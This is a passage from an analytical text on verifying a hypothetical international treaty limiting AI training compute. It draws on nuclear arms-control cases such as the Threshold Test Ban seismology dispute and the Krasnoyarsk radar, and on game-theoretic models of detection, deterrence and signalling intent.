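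Better monitoring can leave a verifier less sure what a flag means. Suppose a state cheats in half of all years, and a flag from the current monitoring system makes cheating 90 per cent likely. The verifier then installs a system that flags 95 per cent of cheating years and only 5 per cent of honest ones. In response, the state cuts its cheating to 5 per cent of years. A flag is now 19 times as likely in a cheating year as in an honest one, but honest years are 19 times as common, so a flag makes cheating only 50 per cent likely. O'Neill used this kind of argument against officials in the Reagan administration who wanted verification to leave as little ambiguity as possible. In the example, each flag is as ambiguous as it could be, but the verifier is much better off because the state cheats a tenth as often.

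Whether to accuse a state depends on the probability that it is cheating and on how much damage each mistake would do. If a false accusation would do four times as much damage as overlooking a real violation, a government should accuse only when the probability of cheating exceeds 80 per cent. With the 5 per cent base rate, one flag would fall far short of that threshold and two independent flags would just meet it. If overlooking a violation would do three times as much damage as a false accusation, the threshold would drop to 25 per cent, and one flag would be enough.

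### What it takes to deter cheating

A government that is thinking of cheating has to weigh what it would gain by escaping detection against what it would lose if the verifier caught it. Let p be the chance of detection, G the gain and L the penalty. Cheating does not pay if

p × L > (1 - p) × G,

which is the same as p > G / (G + L).

To deter cheating, the chance of detection has to exceed 50 per cent if the gain from cheating equals the penalty for being caught. A 10 per cent chance is enough if the penalty is ten times the gain, but the chance must exceed 91 per cent if the gain is ten times the penalty. A government that expected a secret model to bring lasting military superiority might value it at 100 times the harm of any trade sanction, and then even a 99 per cent chance of detection would not quite deter it.

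The verifier can influence the chance of detection by choosing how often to inspect. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) defines an inspection game as a mathematical model of an inspector checking on somebody who may have an interest in breaking a legal obligation. In a simple version, an inspection costs the verifier 1 unit, always finds cheating and prevents 20 units of harm. If the verifier inspected every year, the state would never cheat and the inspections would be wasted, but if it never inspected, the state would always cheat. The game is in equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, only when the verifier inspects with probability G / (G + L) and the state cheats in 5 per cent of years. Here G is the state's gain from undetected cheating and L is its loss if caught. At that rate of cheating, the harm an inspection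 can be expected to prevent (0.05 × 20) equals its cost.

The verifier can do better by committing in advance to inspect slightly more often than G / (G + L). The state would then lose by cheating and so have no reason to do it, which Avenhaus and colleagues regard as the ideal result. This is a good reason to write the rate of random inspections into a treaty instead of leaving it to each year's budget.

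These calculations and Cankaya's argument that imperfect checks can be enough both assume that the state cares about getting caught. Cankaya relies on the idea of a "covert adversary", a term the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell used for an opponent that cheats only if it expects to stay hidden. Cankaya concedes that a state could practise on a secret copy of the monitoring equipment and use only the attacks that had worked there. The chance of catching a real attempt might then be lower than in public tests.

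The more serious objection is that, because genuine malfunctions occur, a cheating state can use them as an excuse. With a 90 per cent chance of detection, cheating is worthwhile only if the gain is more than nine times the penalty. If the state can blame a malfunction for half of the flags it causes, its chance of being penalised falls to 45 per cent, and cheating becomes worthwhile once the gain exceeds about 80 per cent of the penalty. The verifier can't solve this by punishing every flag, because honest states would also be punished and would have less reason to stay in the treaty. Cankaya cites the mistaken assessments of Iraq's weapons programmes as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

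Cankaya replies that the two sides should agree beforehand on how to investigate. They would test the equipment to learn which false alarms are typical. After a flag, the prover would disclose more and more until investigators could tell whether the cause was technical error or malice. Investigators might rerun the record on other machines, examine the fault logs and then draw a larger sample from the same chips. A random memory fault should affect all kinds of job equally, whereas mismatches from a hidden project would be concentrated in the jobs the prover wanted to conceal. If investigators could prove the cause of 80 per cent of the flags that cheating produced, the chance of a cheater being penalised would rise to 72 per cent, and cheating would be worthwhile only if the gain exceeded about 2.6 times the penalty.

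Agreed investigations also make it politically easier to follow up a flag. In Parshall's scheme for finding hidden chips, for instance, an inspector visits a business whose electricity use is suspiciously steady, without anyone having to accuse it of anything first.

The reply is convincing for hardware faults, because engineers can often reproduce them. It is less convincing when the dispute is about who ordered a run, because recomputing the run can't show that. Sorting anomalies into error and malice also leaves out the case where a company deceives its own government, so that the company acted maliciously but the state did not. Cankaya lists how to design a procedure that would satisfy both sides as an open question.

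### Which breaches matter, and how soon inspectors must find them

Nuclear inspectors have standards for how much missing material matters and how quickly they should detect the loss. The IAEA measures the amount against a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one bomb. For plutonium, it is 8 kilograms.

The IAEA bases its standard for detection speed on conversion time, the time a state would need to turn nuclear material into weapon parts. This is about 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal and one to three months for plutonium in spent reactor fuel. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the agency's rule that detection time should roughly match conversion time. The agency cautiously assumes that the state has already built the secret facilities, tested its methods and made the rest of the weapon.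 It may accept a longer detection time if it has concluded that a state has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

An AI treaty could not define a significant quantity by the number of chips alone, because a smaller cluster can do the same work if it runs for longer. The threshold could be higher if inspectors were able to find hidden clusters sooner. On the same assumptions as before, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 2.9 million chip-days. If inspectors were confident of finding any hidden cluster within 90 days, only clusters of more than about 32,000 H100s could finish such a run before being found. If finding one took a year, 8,000 chips would be enough. Under the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP, both numbers would be a hundred times smaller.

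Parshall aims to find hidden sites within two years, because a developer would have little reason to train for longer. Suppose a developer wants the best model by a fixed date and must use the chips and methods available when training begins. Starting T years before that date gives it T years of computing, but with technology T years older. If progress makes each year's computing more effective at a continuous rate g, the useful total is proportional to T × e^(-gT), which is largest when T = 1/g. For a strict treaty, Parshall uses annual growth of 6 per cent in hardware, 50 per cent in methods and 3 per cent in spending. Adding their natural logarithms gives a g of about 0.49, so the longest worthwhile run is about two years. With the annual rates Parshall uses for today, 1.37-fold for hardware and threefold for methods, it would be less than nine months even without growth in spending.

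A hidden run would sensibly last two years at most, so a two-year deadline for detection can't guarantee that inspectors find a shorter run before it finishes. The 100-day run described earlier would end long before the deadline. It could also begin and end between two of the IAEA's conclusions about a state, which Krawec says come roughly once a year.

If inspectors found that run on day 40, the other government could demand that it stop while the model was only partly trained. Finding it on day 101 would provide little warning because, as Daley says, copies of the finished model might already have spread. The other government could still strengthen its defences or impose sanctions, but no inspector could be sure of removing every copy, whereas a state that gives up 8 kilograms of plutonium no longer has it.

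Late detection also weakens deterrence. The condition above assumes that a state loses its gain when the verifier catches it. If the state has already finished and copied the model, it keeps the gain and suffers only the penalty. Cheating would then leave the state worse off on average only if the expected penalty, p × L, were greater than the gain, G. If the gain were ten times the penalty, even certain detection would not be enough to deter cheating.

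A mixture of early and late detection is more likely. Suppose inspectors catch 95 per cent of cheating. If every detection came in time, cheating would be worthwhile only if the gain was more than 19 times the penalty. If half the detections came too late, the gain would need to be only about 1.8 times the penalty. The IAEA similarly attributes the deterrent effect of its inspections to "the risk of early detection", but calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable". The figures here are also imprecise, because nobody knows how much a rival government values a secret model.

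### The Threshold Test Ban dispute

The United States and the Soviet Union argued for more than a decade about whether certain anomalies were treaty violations. Under the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in July 1974, neither country could test a nuclear weapon with a yield above 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The US Senate did not approve the treaty until 1990, but both governments said they had observed the limit since 1976.

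According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations between 1981 and 1990. Outside government, the Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) also treated Soviet violations as fact.

The evidence came from earthquake monitoring stations. Seismologists measured the strength of the waves from each explosion, expressed it as a magnitude and converted the magnitude into a yield. The conversion relied mainly on American tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the waves' energy. The rock beneath the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan is colder and transmits the waves better, so a Soviet explosion looked larger than a Nevada test of the same yield. This error was foreseeable, because in 1965 the Nevada formula had given an estimate of 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton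 American test in Alaska.

Seismologists could remove the error by subtracting a correction from the magnitude, but they disagreed with the government about how large it should be. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, give the conversion for large explosions in Nevada as

log10(yield in kilotons) = 1.25 × magnitude - 4.95.

Applying it to a magnitude of 6.2, which the largest Soviet tests under the treaty reached, gives these results:

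| Correction subtracted from the magnitude | Estimated yield |
|---|---|
| None | 630 kilotons |
| 0.2, the US government's choice in 1977 | 355 kilotons |
| 0.35, from one seismological method | 230 kilotons |
| 0.45, which Evernden and Marsh consider most accurate | 173 kilotons |

Estimates from surface waves, which the hot rock under Nevada hardly affects, supported the correction of 0.45. For 33 Soviet tests, the uncorrected estimates were three to four times as high as those from surface waves, and a correction of about 0.45 brought the two into line for the Kazakh site. A separate comparison of wave travel times gave the same figure.

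The government's scientific reviewers agreed in 1977 that a correction was necessary, but they recommended only about half of what the data suggested. Van der Vink and Paine explain that the reviewers wanted to be fairly sure of not underestimating Soviet tests, a choice that made false accusations more likely. The error also affected every test at the site in the same direction, so a long series of high readings was not much stronger evidence of a violation than a few.

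Random errors also remained. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for Congress by the Office of Technology Assessment, reported that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had estimated yields above the 150-kiloton limit. When analysts applied the same methods to American tests, about as many had estimated yields above the limit. This would be expected if both countries sometimes tested close to 150 kilotons, since about half of the estimates for such tests would be too high.

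Officials argued that uncertainty in yield estimates gave the Soviet Union room to cheat. The estimates were accurate to within a factor of two, so a test estimated at 150 kilotons might really have been 300, as a Defense Department witness told senators. The Office of Technology Assessment replied that a 300-kiloton test had less than a 1 in 40 chance of registering as 150 or less; the chance of three such tests all doing so was about 1 in 64,000. A Soviet planner also had to consider that a 300-kiloton test might look like 450. These odds apply only to random errors. A state that knew of a bias in its favour could exploit it every time, but in this case the bias worked against the Soviet Union.

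In June 1988, the director of the US arms control agency told Congress that the government could not yet verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt, and added, "That is why we say that it is likely the Soviets are violating". This reasoning is mistaken, because a measurement that cannot exclude cheating may be almost as probable if the state is honest as if it is cheating, in which case it should barely change anyone's estimate of whether the state is cheating.

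The seismologists' case did not fully clear the Soviet Union. Even after the larger correction, Evernden and Marsh calculated yields of 155 to 195 kilotons for the five largest tests since 1978, averaging about 175. The random error in each estimate was only about 10 kilotons, so chance alone probably does not explain the whole group. Either the tests were slightly too large, or the calculations still contained a small error that affected every estimate. Evernden and Marsh expected to find such an error.

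The excess would have mattered little in any case, because they saw no technical advantage in testing at 175 kilotons rather than 150. The treaty also came with an understanding, called the "whoops" clause, that allowed for one or two slight, unintentional breaches a year, because designers cannot predict a yield exactly. Whether a test of 160 kilotons was a violation could therefore depend on intent, which seismometers could not detect.

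Some of these critics had their own views about nuclear testing, and their work overlaps. Van der Vink directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study, and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had set up monitoring stations near the Soviet test site. Their agreement with that study therefore doesn't independently confirm it. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's statistical analysis also found the Soviet tests consistent with the 150-kiloton limit. This finding carries more weight because the laboratory designed American nuclear weapons and had an interest in continued testing.

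In 1988, Soviet scientists went to Nevada for a joint experiment with the United States. They watched an American nuclear test being measured with CORRTEX, the method the Reagan administration favoured, in which technicians lower a cable into a hole beside the bomb and measure how fast the shock wave crushes the cable. CORRTEX gave a yield of 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit, while Soviet seismologists estimated 140 kilotons from their own distant stations. The State Department declared that the test conformed with the treaty.

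It was probably right, since CORRTEX had an uncertainty of about 30 per cent and an explosion well below 150 kilotons could have produced those readings. But American officials had given their own test the benefit of the doubt, which they had denied to Soviet tests. The experiment undermined the idea that a reading above the limit was enough to establish a violation, even with the method Washington trusted most, though it did not prove that earlier Soviet tests had been legal.

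In its next report on Soviet compliance, in February 1990, the government dropped the charge of "likely" violations and said only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit. The Senate approved the treaty that September.

An exchange of test data could have resolved much of the dispute years earlier. The treaty required each country to provide the yields of two explosions at each type of test site, which would have allowed the other to calibrate its formula. But the exchange was due only after ratification, and the Senate held up ratification partly because senators doubted the measurements. The two governments exchanged the data in June 1988, twelve years after they began observing the limit. The parties to an AI treaty could avoid this problem by calibrating their equipment before any limit took effect. Each could run agreed computations on its own chips while the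 other measured the chips' power use.

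## What intent means and what compliance can reveal about it

With an earlier exchange of test data, Washington would have known how large the Soviet explosions were, but not whether Soviet designers meant to exceed 150 kilotons or what Soviet leaders wanted the weapons for. The last two questions are both about intent, but evidence that answers one may not help answer the other. In arguments about treaties, "intent" can mean the purpose of a single act, a government's plan for the treaty, or its wider political aims.

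A breach is intentional if someone with authority chose it, knowing it broke the rule. A government's plan for the treaty is what it intends to do about its commitment in the coming years. It may plan to keep the treaty, break out of it, or hedge by obeying for now while preparing to leave quickly. Wider political aims are what the state wants from its rivals and neighbours. Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), a study of how governments judged their adversaries, classifies states by these aims. Expansionist states are determined to extend their power. Opportunistic states would like more power but don't pursue it when they expect to lose a lot by doing so, and status quo states want only to keep their position.

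Suppose that, in the reference case, investigators find a minister's signed order for an undeclared training run. The order shows that the run was deliberate, but the government might have wanted only a one-time test of what such a model could do, might be hedging because it suspects the other side of cheating, or might have begun to break out of the treaty. Its wider aims are even less certain, since it could have signed the same order whether it only feared falling behind or wanted to dominate its neighbours.

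Predicting a government's conduct from its aims is no more reliable. An expansionist government might comply for ten years because the treaty slows its rival, and a government with no such ambitions might withdraw openly because it no longer trusts the inspections.

### Why compliance under strong monitoring says little about aims

The obvious way to judge a rival's aims is to see whether it keeps its agreements. In July 1937, Britain's ambassador in Berlin, Nevile Henderson, applied this test to the Anglo-German Naval Agreement, which limited the size of the German navy. He wrote in a letter quoted by Yarhi-Milo that he was disinclined to believe Germany had aggressive intentions against Britain "unless and until she goes back on" the agreement. Hitler renounced it in April 1939, six weeks after German troops occupied Prague. By then the British cabinet had changed its mind about him for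 other reasons.

The general argument against such tests runs as follows:

1. Behaviour is evidence of a state's aims only if states with different aims would behave differently.
2. A hostile state obeys a rule when it expects cheating to cost more than it gains.
3. Strong monitoring, backed by penalties, creates that expectation in most states, including hostile ones.
4. Hostile and benign states therefore comply at nearly the same rate, so compliance is weak evidence of which kind a state is.

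Here, a hostile state is one that would use a lead in AI to coerce its rival. Suppose an analyst initially thinks a rival is as likely to be hostile as benign. The table applies the same odds calculation used for flags to invented rates of behaviour.

| What the rival does | Benign states that would do it | Hostile states that would do it | Chance that the rival is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies for a year under strong monitoring | 98% | 95% | 49% |
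| Commits a violation | 2% | 5% | 71% |
| Takes a costly voluntary step | 60% | 10% | 14% |
| Does not take that step | 40% | 90% | 69% |

A year of compliance lowers the analyst's estimate by one percentage point. Ten years would lower it to 42 per cent if each year counted as fresh evidence. That assumption overstates the evidence, because whatever deterred the state in one year probably deterred it in the next. The voluntary step is much more informative because few hostile states would take it.

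Compliance would be stronger evidence of a state's aims if hostile states expected to get away with cheating. But if monitoring is too weak to deter cheating, analysts usually can't tell whether the state has complied. Ideally, they would have a clear view of a state that thinks nobody is watching, but they get one mainly when an intelligence source stays secret or when archives open decades later.

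The Soviet record fits this argument. Soviet leaders kept their nuclear tests, which foreign seismometers could measure, at or near the treaty limit. In the same years, they ran a huge biological weapons programme, Biopreparat, in breach of a convention that had no inspectors. An analyst who had concluded from the nuclear tests that Moscow respected arms treaties would have been wrong about biological weapons. Monitoring may not fully explain the difference, though, because the Soviet Union had little to gain from slightly larger nuclear tests and may have expected to gain a lot from biological weapons.

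The third premise can fail. A hostile government that valued a secret model far more than it feared any penalty would cheat despite strong monitoring, so continued compliance would then be some evidence of benign aims. But a hostile government might prefer to wait. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that a rising state has a strong incentive to cooperate while it is still weak, because revealing hostile aims early would lead others to hold it back. In the early 2000s, China cooperated with institutions led by the United States, and American observers could not tell whether it accepted them or was waiting until it was strong enough to challenge them.

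### Signals that are hard to fake

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the American political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished two kinds of evidence, signals and indices. *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics*, a profile of him, describes signals as statements or gestures that a state can make "on the cheap", and indices as behaviour that demands too much of a state, or is too basic to it, to fake easily. A summit statement about responsible AI is a signal, while how a country allocates its electricity and best engineers is closer to an index.

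Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, described two ways leaders can make a signal believable. They can tie their hands by making a public commitment that voters would punish them for only if they broke it. They can also sink costs by paying for something in advance, such as mobilising troops, which they can't recover whatever they do next.

Leaders often use signals to make threats believable, but Andrew Kydd's work concerns reassurance, in which a state tries to show that its goals are compatible with its rival's. In the models Yoder summarises, neither state knows whether the other would rather cooperate or exploit a partner that trusted it. Kydd suggested that two such states could begin with a trade treaty and, if both kept it, move on to a security treaty. Yoder objects that a state's goals may be compatible with its rival's on trade but not on security, so a state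 that behaves well in one area may not do so in the other.

A reassuring step has to cost a hostile state more than its rival's trust is worth to it, while costing a benign state less. Let R be what a benign state gains if its rival trusts it. A hostile state gains R + D, where D is the value of the chance to dominate the rival later. If a step costs a benign state b and a hostile state h, only the benign state will take it when

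b < R and h > R + D.

This helps explain why Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, expect sunk costs to fail as a signal. They ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. Money spent in advance costs both kinds of state the same. For only the non-hostile state to pay, the price would have to be both below R and above R + D, which is impossible. If R is 10 and D is 90, both would pay 5, but only the hostile state would pay 50, so willingness to pay the higher price would, if anything, be a reason for suspicion.

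Tied hands are better in principle because only a state that breaks its word faces a penalty. But Patell and Guest doubt that the penalty would be severe enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the United States gained from the breach. Foreign disapproval would also matter less to a country that AI had made overwhelmingly powerful.

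### Which steps in AI would be informative

Accepting an equal limit, such as the same compute threshold for both countries, is weak evidence of benign aims. Yoder points out that an arms control agreement reassures a rival only if its terms favour that rival, because a hostile state would also sign an agreement that left it no weaker. A state would reveal more by exposing itself in a way that a hostile state would be especially reluctant to accept.

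A government could open its data centres to inspectors before the treaty required it. If the government chose the sites, even a hostile state could make this offer at little risk by moving its secret work elsewhere. The offer would be more informative about intent if inspectors chose the sites from chip sales records at short notice, because a state with something to hide would risk being caught. It would also put an honest state's trade and military secrets at greater risk.

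A state could also place chips where its rival could seize or disable them. This resembles the escrow arrangements that Patell and Guest consider, in which a state hands over assets and forfeits them if it breaks its commitment. The loss falls mainly on a state that cheats, as the condition above requires, but the stake has to be very large. Suppose a country owns a million H100-equivalents and places 300,000 of them within its rival's reach. If it broke out and lost them all, the remaining 700,000 could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in about four days instead of three, on the same assumptions as before. Stretching the run to 100 days would require putting about 97 per cent of the country's chips at risk. Few governments would do that, however benign their aims, because the rival might seize the chips without any breach.

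Slowing down while ahead is probably the most informative of these steps. A state that is behind loses nothing by proposing a pause, so its proposal reveals little about its aims. A leader that pauses gives up part of its lead, and a hostile leader loses more because it wanted to use that lead against others. A benign leader still has reason to hesitate. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) reports that when an interviewer asked US Vice President JD Vance whether the United States would pause if the risks became intolerable, he said he didn't know, because China might carry on. The paper treats this as a problem that verification could solve. A pause in training would also give up less of the lead than it appeared to if researchers kept improving their methods during it.

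Commercial motives make intent harder to infer. A company might delay a model because it lacks chips, the model is disappointing, or its lawyers are worried. In the table, a costly voluntary step lowers the chance of hostility to 14 per cent. If companies would have slowed down for business reasons half the time anyway, a slowdown would occur 80 per cent of the time in benign states and 55 per cent of the time in hostile ones, and observing one would lower the chance of hostility only to 41 per cent.

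*Decoding Intentions* (2023), an early study of AI signalling by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, raised this problem. It recommended that governments include costly signals in their planning exercises, but cautioned that some audiences would find the signals confusing and that openness could conflict with privacy and security. It also noted that private companies lead much of AI development and may not want what their governments want.

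Foreign governments may not make that distinction. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military writers who treated AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from the British company DeepMind, as a sign of American state power, presumably because DeepMind belonged to Google. Beijing could therefore mistake a company's caution or boasting for US policy and be wrongly reassured or alarmed. A government could reduce the confusion by legally requiring every company to slow down. The slowdown would then clearly be the government's decision, and the government would bear the political consequences.

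A state might try to avoid the question of aims by making it impossible to use its AI against a rival. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. The state could do this by building only systems that lack dangerous capabilities or reliably refuse to use them. But the rival would have to check this, and would face the same problems of correctness and completeness as a treaty verifier. Developers also can't yet make a system refuse reliably, and an ordinary research model might help invent a weapon that works without AI.

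### What leaders and intelligence agencies look at

Signalling theory describes what a rational observer should learn, but governments often draw different conclusions. In a 1968 article on misperception, Jervis argued that decision-makers tend to fit new information into their existing beliefs, especially when the information is ambiguous. To find out which evidence governments used, Yarhi-Milo examined more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports from Britain in the 1930s, the Carter administration and Reagan's second term, and interviewed former officials.

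Even when a state makes large sacrifices, observers can disagree about its intentions, as US officials did about the Soviet Union in the late 1980s. Mikhail Gorbachev accepted deeper cuts than the United States in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, began to withdraw Soviet troops from Afghanistan and proposed competitive elections at home. Ronald Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz, became convinced in 1988 that Soviet aims had changed. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary until late 1987, saw the same concessions and later wrote that they did not mean the Soviet Union had "given up its long-term aggressive designs".

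Reagan also gave weight to evidence that, in theory, should have counted for little. He often cited his impressions of Gorbachev from their four summits, and he was struck when people whose names he had passed to Gorbachev began receiving permission to leave the Soviet Union. American intelligence agencies concentrated on Soviet weapons instead. They treated Gorbachev's initiatives as tactics and did not revise their joint view of Soviet aims until mid-1989, about a year after Reagan revised his.

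The British case was similar. The military chiefs estimated the danger of war largely from the pace of German rearmament. Neville Chamberlain relied on his meetings with Hitler, and after one in September 1938 wrote that "here was a man who could be relied upon". Yarhi-Milo does not try to determine which observers were right. With hindsight, trusting personal impressions turned out well for Reagan and very badly for Chamberlain, so the method deserves little trust.

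All the observers were officials of Western democracies, because comparable archives from other governments were not available. For a treaty between the United States and China, the findings therefore give some idea of how Washington might judge Beijing's conduct, but much less of how Beijing might judge Washington's. Even in Washington, an inspection report that reassured the president might not reassure the intelligence agencies, or vice versa.

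### Whether intentions can be known at all

Some scholars think no amount of evidence would be enough to establish a state's intentions. Rosato (2014), in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, argues that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour is a reliable guide to its intentions, so great powers will keep competing. His later book, *Intentions in Great Power Politics*, re-examines periods that other historians have seen as times of trust, including the end of the Cold War, and finds that the governments were still acutely uncertain about each other. The views of Weinberger and the intelligence agencies support this finding, though Reagan's growing confidence seems to be evidence against it.

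In the chapter *Against Optimism*, Rosato also rejects the idea that many weak clues can add up to a reliable judgement. If four clues are independent and each is twice as likely from a benign state as from a hostile one, together they lower a 50 per cent chance of hostility to about 6 per cent. But the clues may not be independent, because a hostile government that wanted to look benign would try to produce all four.

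Glaser, Kydd and colleagues disputed his conclusions in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (2015), and Yoder has since taken a middle position. He thinks reassurance is harder than making a threat believable, but that partly credible signals remain possible. A declining state can even learn more about its rival's intentions by withdrawing from a region and watching what the rival does there. The withdrawal removes a constraint on the rival, so a hostile state has less reason to keep hiding its hostility. The equivalent in AI would be to relax a restriction deliberately and see whether the other side took advantage, which would be a dangerous experiment if a single training run could matter.

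A more practical reply to Rosato is that governments rarely need to be confident. Patell and Guest point out that a rival may doubt that AI could give the United States a decisive advantage, that the United States would be the country to get it, and that it would use the advantage to threaten the rival's survival. If the rival gives each step a 50 per cent chance, assuming the earlier steps happen, it sees a 12.5 per cent chance of the outcome it fears. A signal that lowered only the chance of the third step, to 14 per cent, would reduce the total to less than 4 per cent. That could be enough to make a preventive attack seem unwise, even though the rival would still be far from certain about American aims.

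### Warning time instead of motives

Many supporters of verification say that a treaty does not need to establish each side's aims, as long as each would have time to respond if the other cheated. Trachtenberg (2025), writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, disagrees. He argues that the United States wants to preserve the international status quo while China and Russia want to overturn it, and that these opposing objectives make meaningful arms control impossible.

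Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that, with enough monitoring, "it does not matter whether either side has revisionist interests". Each side would detect the other's cheating immediately and respond, so neither would need to trust the other. Coe and Vaynman still don't think agreements are easy to reach, because the necessary monitoring can expose military secrets. But the superpowers reached agreements during the Cold War despite opposing aims, mostly on weapons that each could monitor without the other's help. Trachtenberg's claim therefore seems too strong.

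Their mathematical model also shows how much this argument depends on speed. In the version without inspections, and leaving out the cost of arming and the discounting of future gains, an agreement can hold if

[λ + τ(1 - λ)] × S ≥ λ × G.

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two states together save by avoiding an arms race or war, and G is what the cheater would gain from success. If λ is 5 per cent and τ is 90 per cent, an agreement can survive when G is up to 18 times as large as S. If secret arming is certain to succeed within one period, the agreement can survive only if G is no larger than S.

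Coe and Vaynman assume that a state can achieve only a little in each period. That assumption is reasonable for building a fleet of warships but may not be for a 100-day training run. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse add that nobody can predict improvements in AI the way nuclear inspectors can estimate how long enriching uranium would take. A government that cannot tell how much warning it would get has more reason to worry about what its rival wants.

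A state's aims can also change after it signs, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. An election or a coup may bring in different leaders, and the same leaders may become more ambitious once dominance looks achievable. Even a perfect assessment of a government's aims at signing would then be out of date. This is a serious objection to relying on reassurance and a reason to prefer continuous monitoring, which can detect preparations by whichever government is in power. Regular diplomacy would also help, since officials who meet every few months have more chances to notice a change.

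Monitoring may give no warning of a change of plan if every preparation is legal. A government could train more engineers, improve its algorithms and stockpile electrical equipment without breaking a compute limit. It might be preparing to break out of the treaty, hedging in case its rival did, or supporting its own industry. The parties could restrict the preparations that shorten breakout most, but each restriction would need its own monitoring.

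### The Krasnoyarsk radar

In mid-1983, American satellites detected a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in central Siberia. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against nuclear missiles. It allowed each superpower to build early-warning radars only along its borders and facing outwards, so that they could not easily direct a nationwide defence. The Krasnoyarsk radar was more than 465 miles from the nearest border, according to the Los Angeles Times (1989), and it faced north-east across Siberia, as Asia Times notes.

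Moscow said that the radar was for tracking satellites, which the treaty permitted. It also accused Washington of breaking the treaty with a new radar at Thule in Greenland. The Soviet paper *Considerations On issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty* sets out this charge. American officials rejected the satellite-tracking explanation. In *U.S. Is Challenged on Soviet Radar*, Kenneth Adelman, the head of the US arms control agency, said that senior officials were "unanimous" in calling the Soviet radar a violation. But he acknowledged that experts disagreed about whether the Soviet Union had also designed it for battle management, which means guiding interceptors towards incoming warheads.

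The disagreement mattered because the two purposes implied different plans for the treaty. A battle-management radar could be part of a breakout, since a state with a nationwide defence might feel safe enough to launch a nuclear attack. An early-warning radar in the wrong place would be a much smaller threat. The Christian Science Monitor's *Krasnoyarsk radar* argued in 1985 that the site was ideal for closing the last gap in Soviet early-warning coverage and of little use for tracking satellites. It described the radar as a hedge against the United States.

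None of these accounts easily explains why Soviet planners chose such a conspicuous breach. They must have known that American satellites would see a building that Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, later compared in size to the Egyptian pyramids. The Los Angeles Times' *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk* pointed out that two smaller radars elsewhere could have done the same job legally. One large radar may have been cheaper or quicker to build. The planners may also have expected their claim that the radar was for tracking satellites to protect them, or thought that Washington would complain but do nothing more, since detecting a breach doesn't guarantee a penalty.

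In October 1989, Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar was "an open violation" of the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. His admission settled whether there had been a breach, but not what the radar was for. The Soviet Union had never finished it or put it into operation, so observers could not determine its purpose by watching how crews used it.

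The confession raised a new question about Soviet intent. One American official told the Los Angeles Times that it was an "encouraging" sign of Soviet thinking, since a government that admitted such things inspired more confidence. The Christian Science Monitor's *And in Moscow* suggested that it also had a tactical purpose. The Reagan administration had used the radar to argue for an American missile defence programme, and Shevardnadze's admission took that argument away. He may have wanted both to inspire confidence and to weaken the case for the programme.

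The two governments could deal with the radar without agreeing on its purpose. A U.S. State Department memorandum proposed two criteria for dismantling the site, neither of which required Moscow to explain its intent. The work would have to eliminate the radar's early-warning capability and restore the lead time the Soviet Union would need to build another early-warning or ABM radar.

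## Why a state may refuse inspection without cheating

A state that has kept every rule may still refuse to let a rival's inspectors into a working AI data centre, because the same halls may hold a company's most valuable files and a government's military projects. The Soviet Union risked less in September 1987, when it let three American congressmen walk through the Krasnoyarsk radar while still denying that the radar broke the ABM Treaty. The building was unfinished and held little working equipment, so the tour gave away few secrets.

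### Enough access to detect cheating, too little to help an attacker

Coe and Vaynman blame this problem, which they call the transparency-security trade-off, for the rarity of arms control. Inspectors need enough access to detect cheating, but what they see may also help their own government win a war or an arms race. The CIA warned in a 1951 report that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviets to hide things but would also put more American secrets at risk.

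In the mathematical model, one state might arm in secret and the other monitors it. An agreement that relies on inspections has to meet two conditions. The first, which also applies to agreements without inspectors, is that the chance of detection has to be high enough to make cheating unattractive. Suppose secret arming has a 5 per cent chance of succeeding within one period, and success would be worth ten times what the two states save by keeping the agreement. The chance of detecting an unfinished attempt then has to be at least 47 per cent.

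The second condition protects the inspected state. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, it is

A + B ≤ P.

A is what the inspecting state could get by using what its inspectors had learned to attack. An "attack" here includes sabotage, support for a coup or a rapid arms build-up. B is what the inspected state could get by expelling the inspectors and arming. P is what lasting peace is worth to the two states together. If A and B add up to more than P, one of the states will do better by leaving, however they divide the benefits of peace.

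Suppose P is 100 and B is 35, so A must not exceed 65. Without inspections, the chance of detection is zero and an attack would be worth 45. The table shows how the value of an attack might rise with access.

| Chance of detection | Value of an attack if inspections reveal little else | Value of an attack if they reveal a lot |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45 | 45 |
| 40% | 53 | 65 |
| 47% | 54 | 69 |
| 100% | 65 | 95 |

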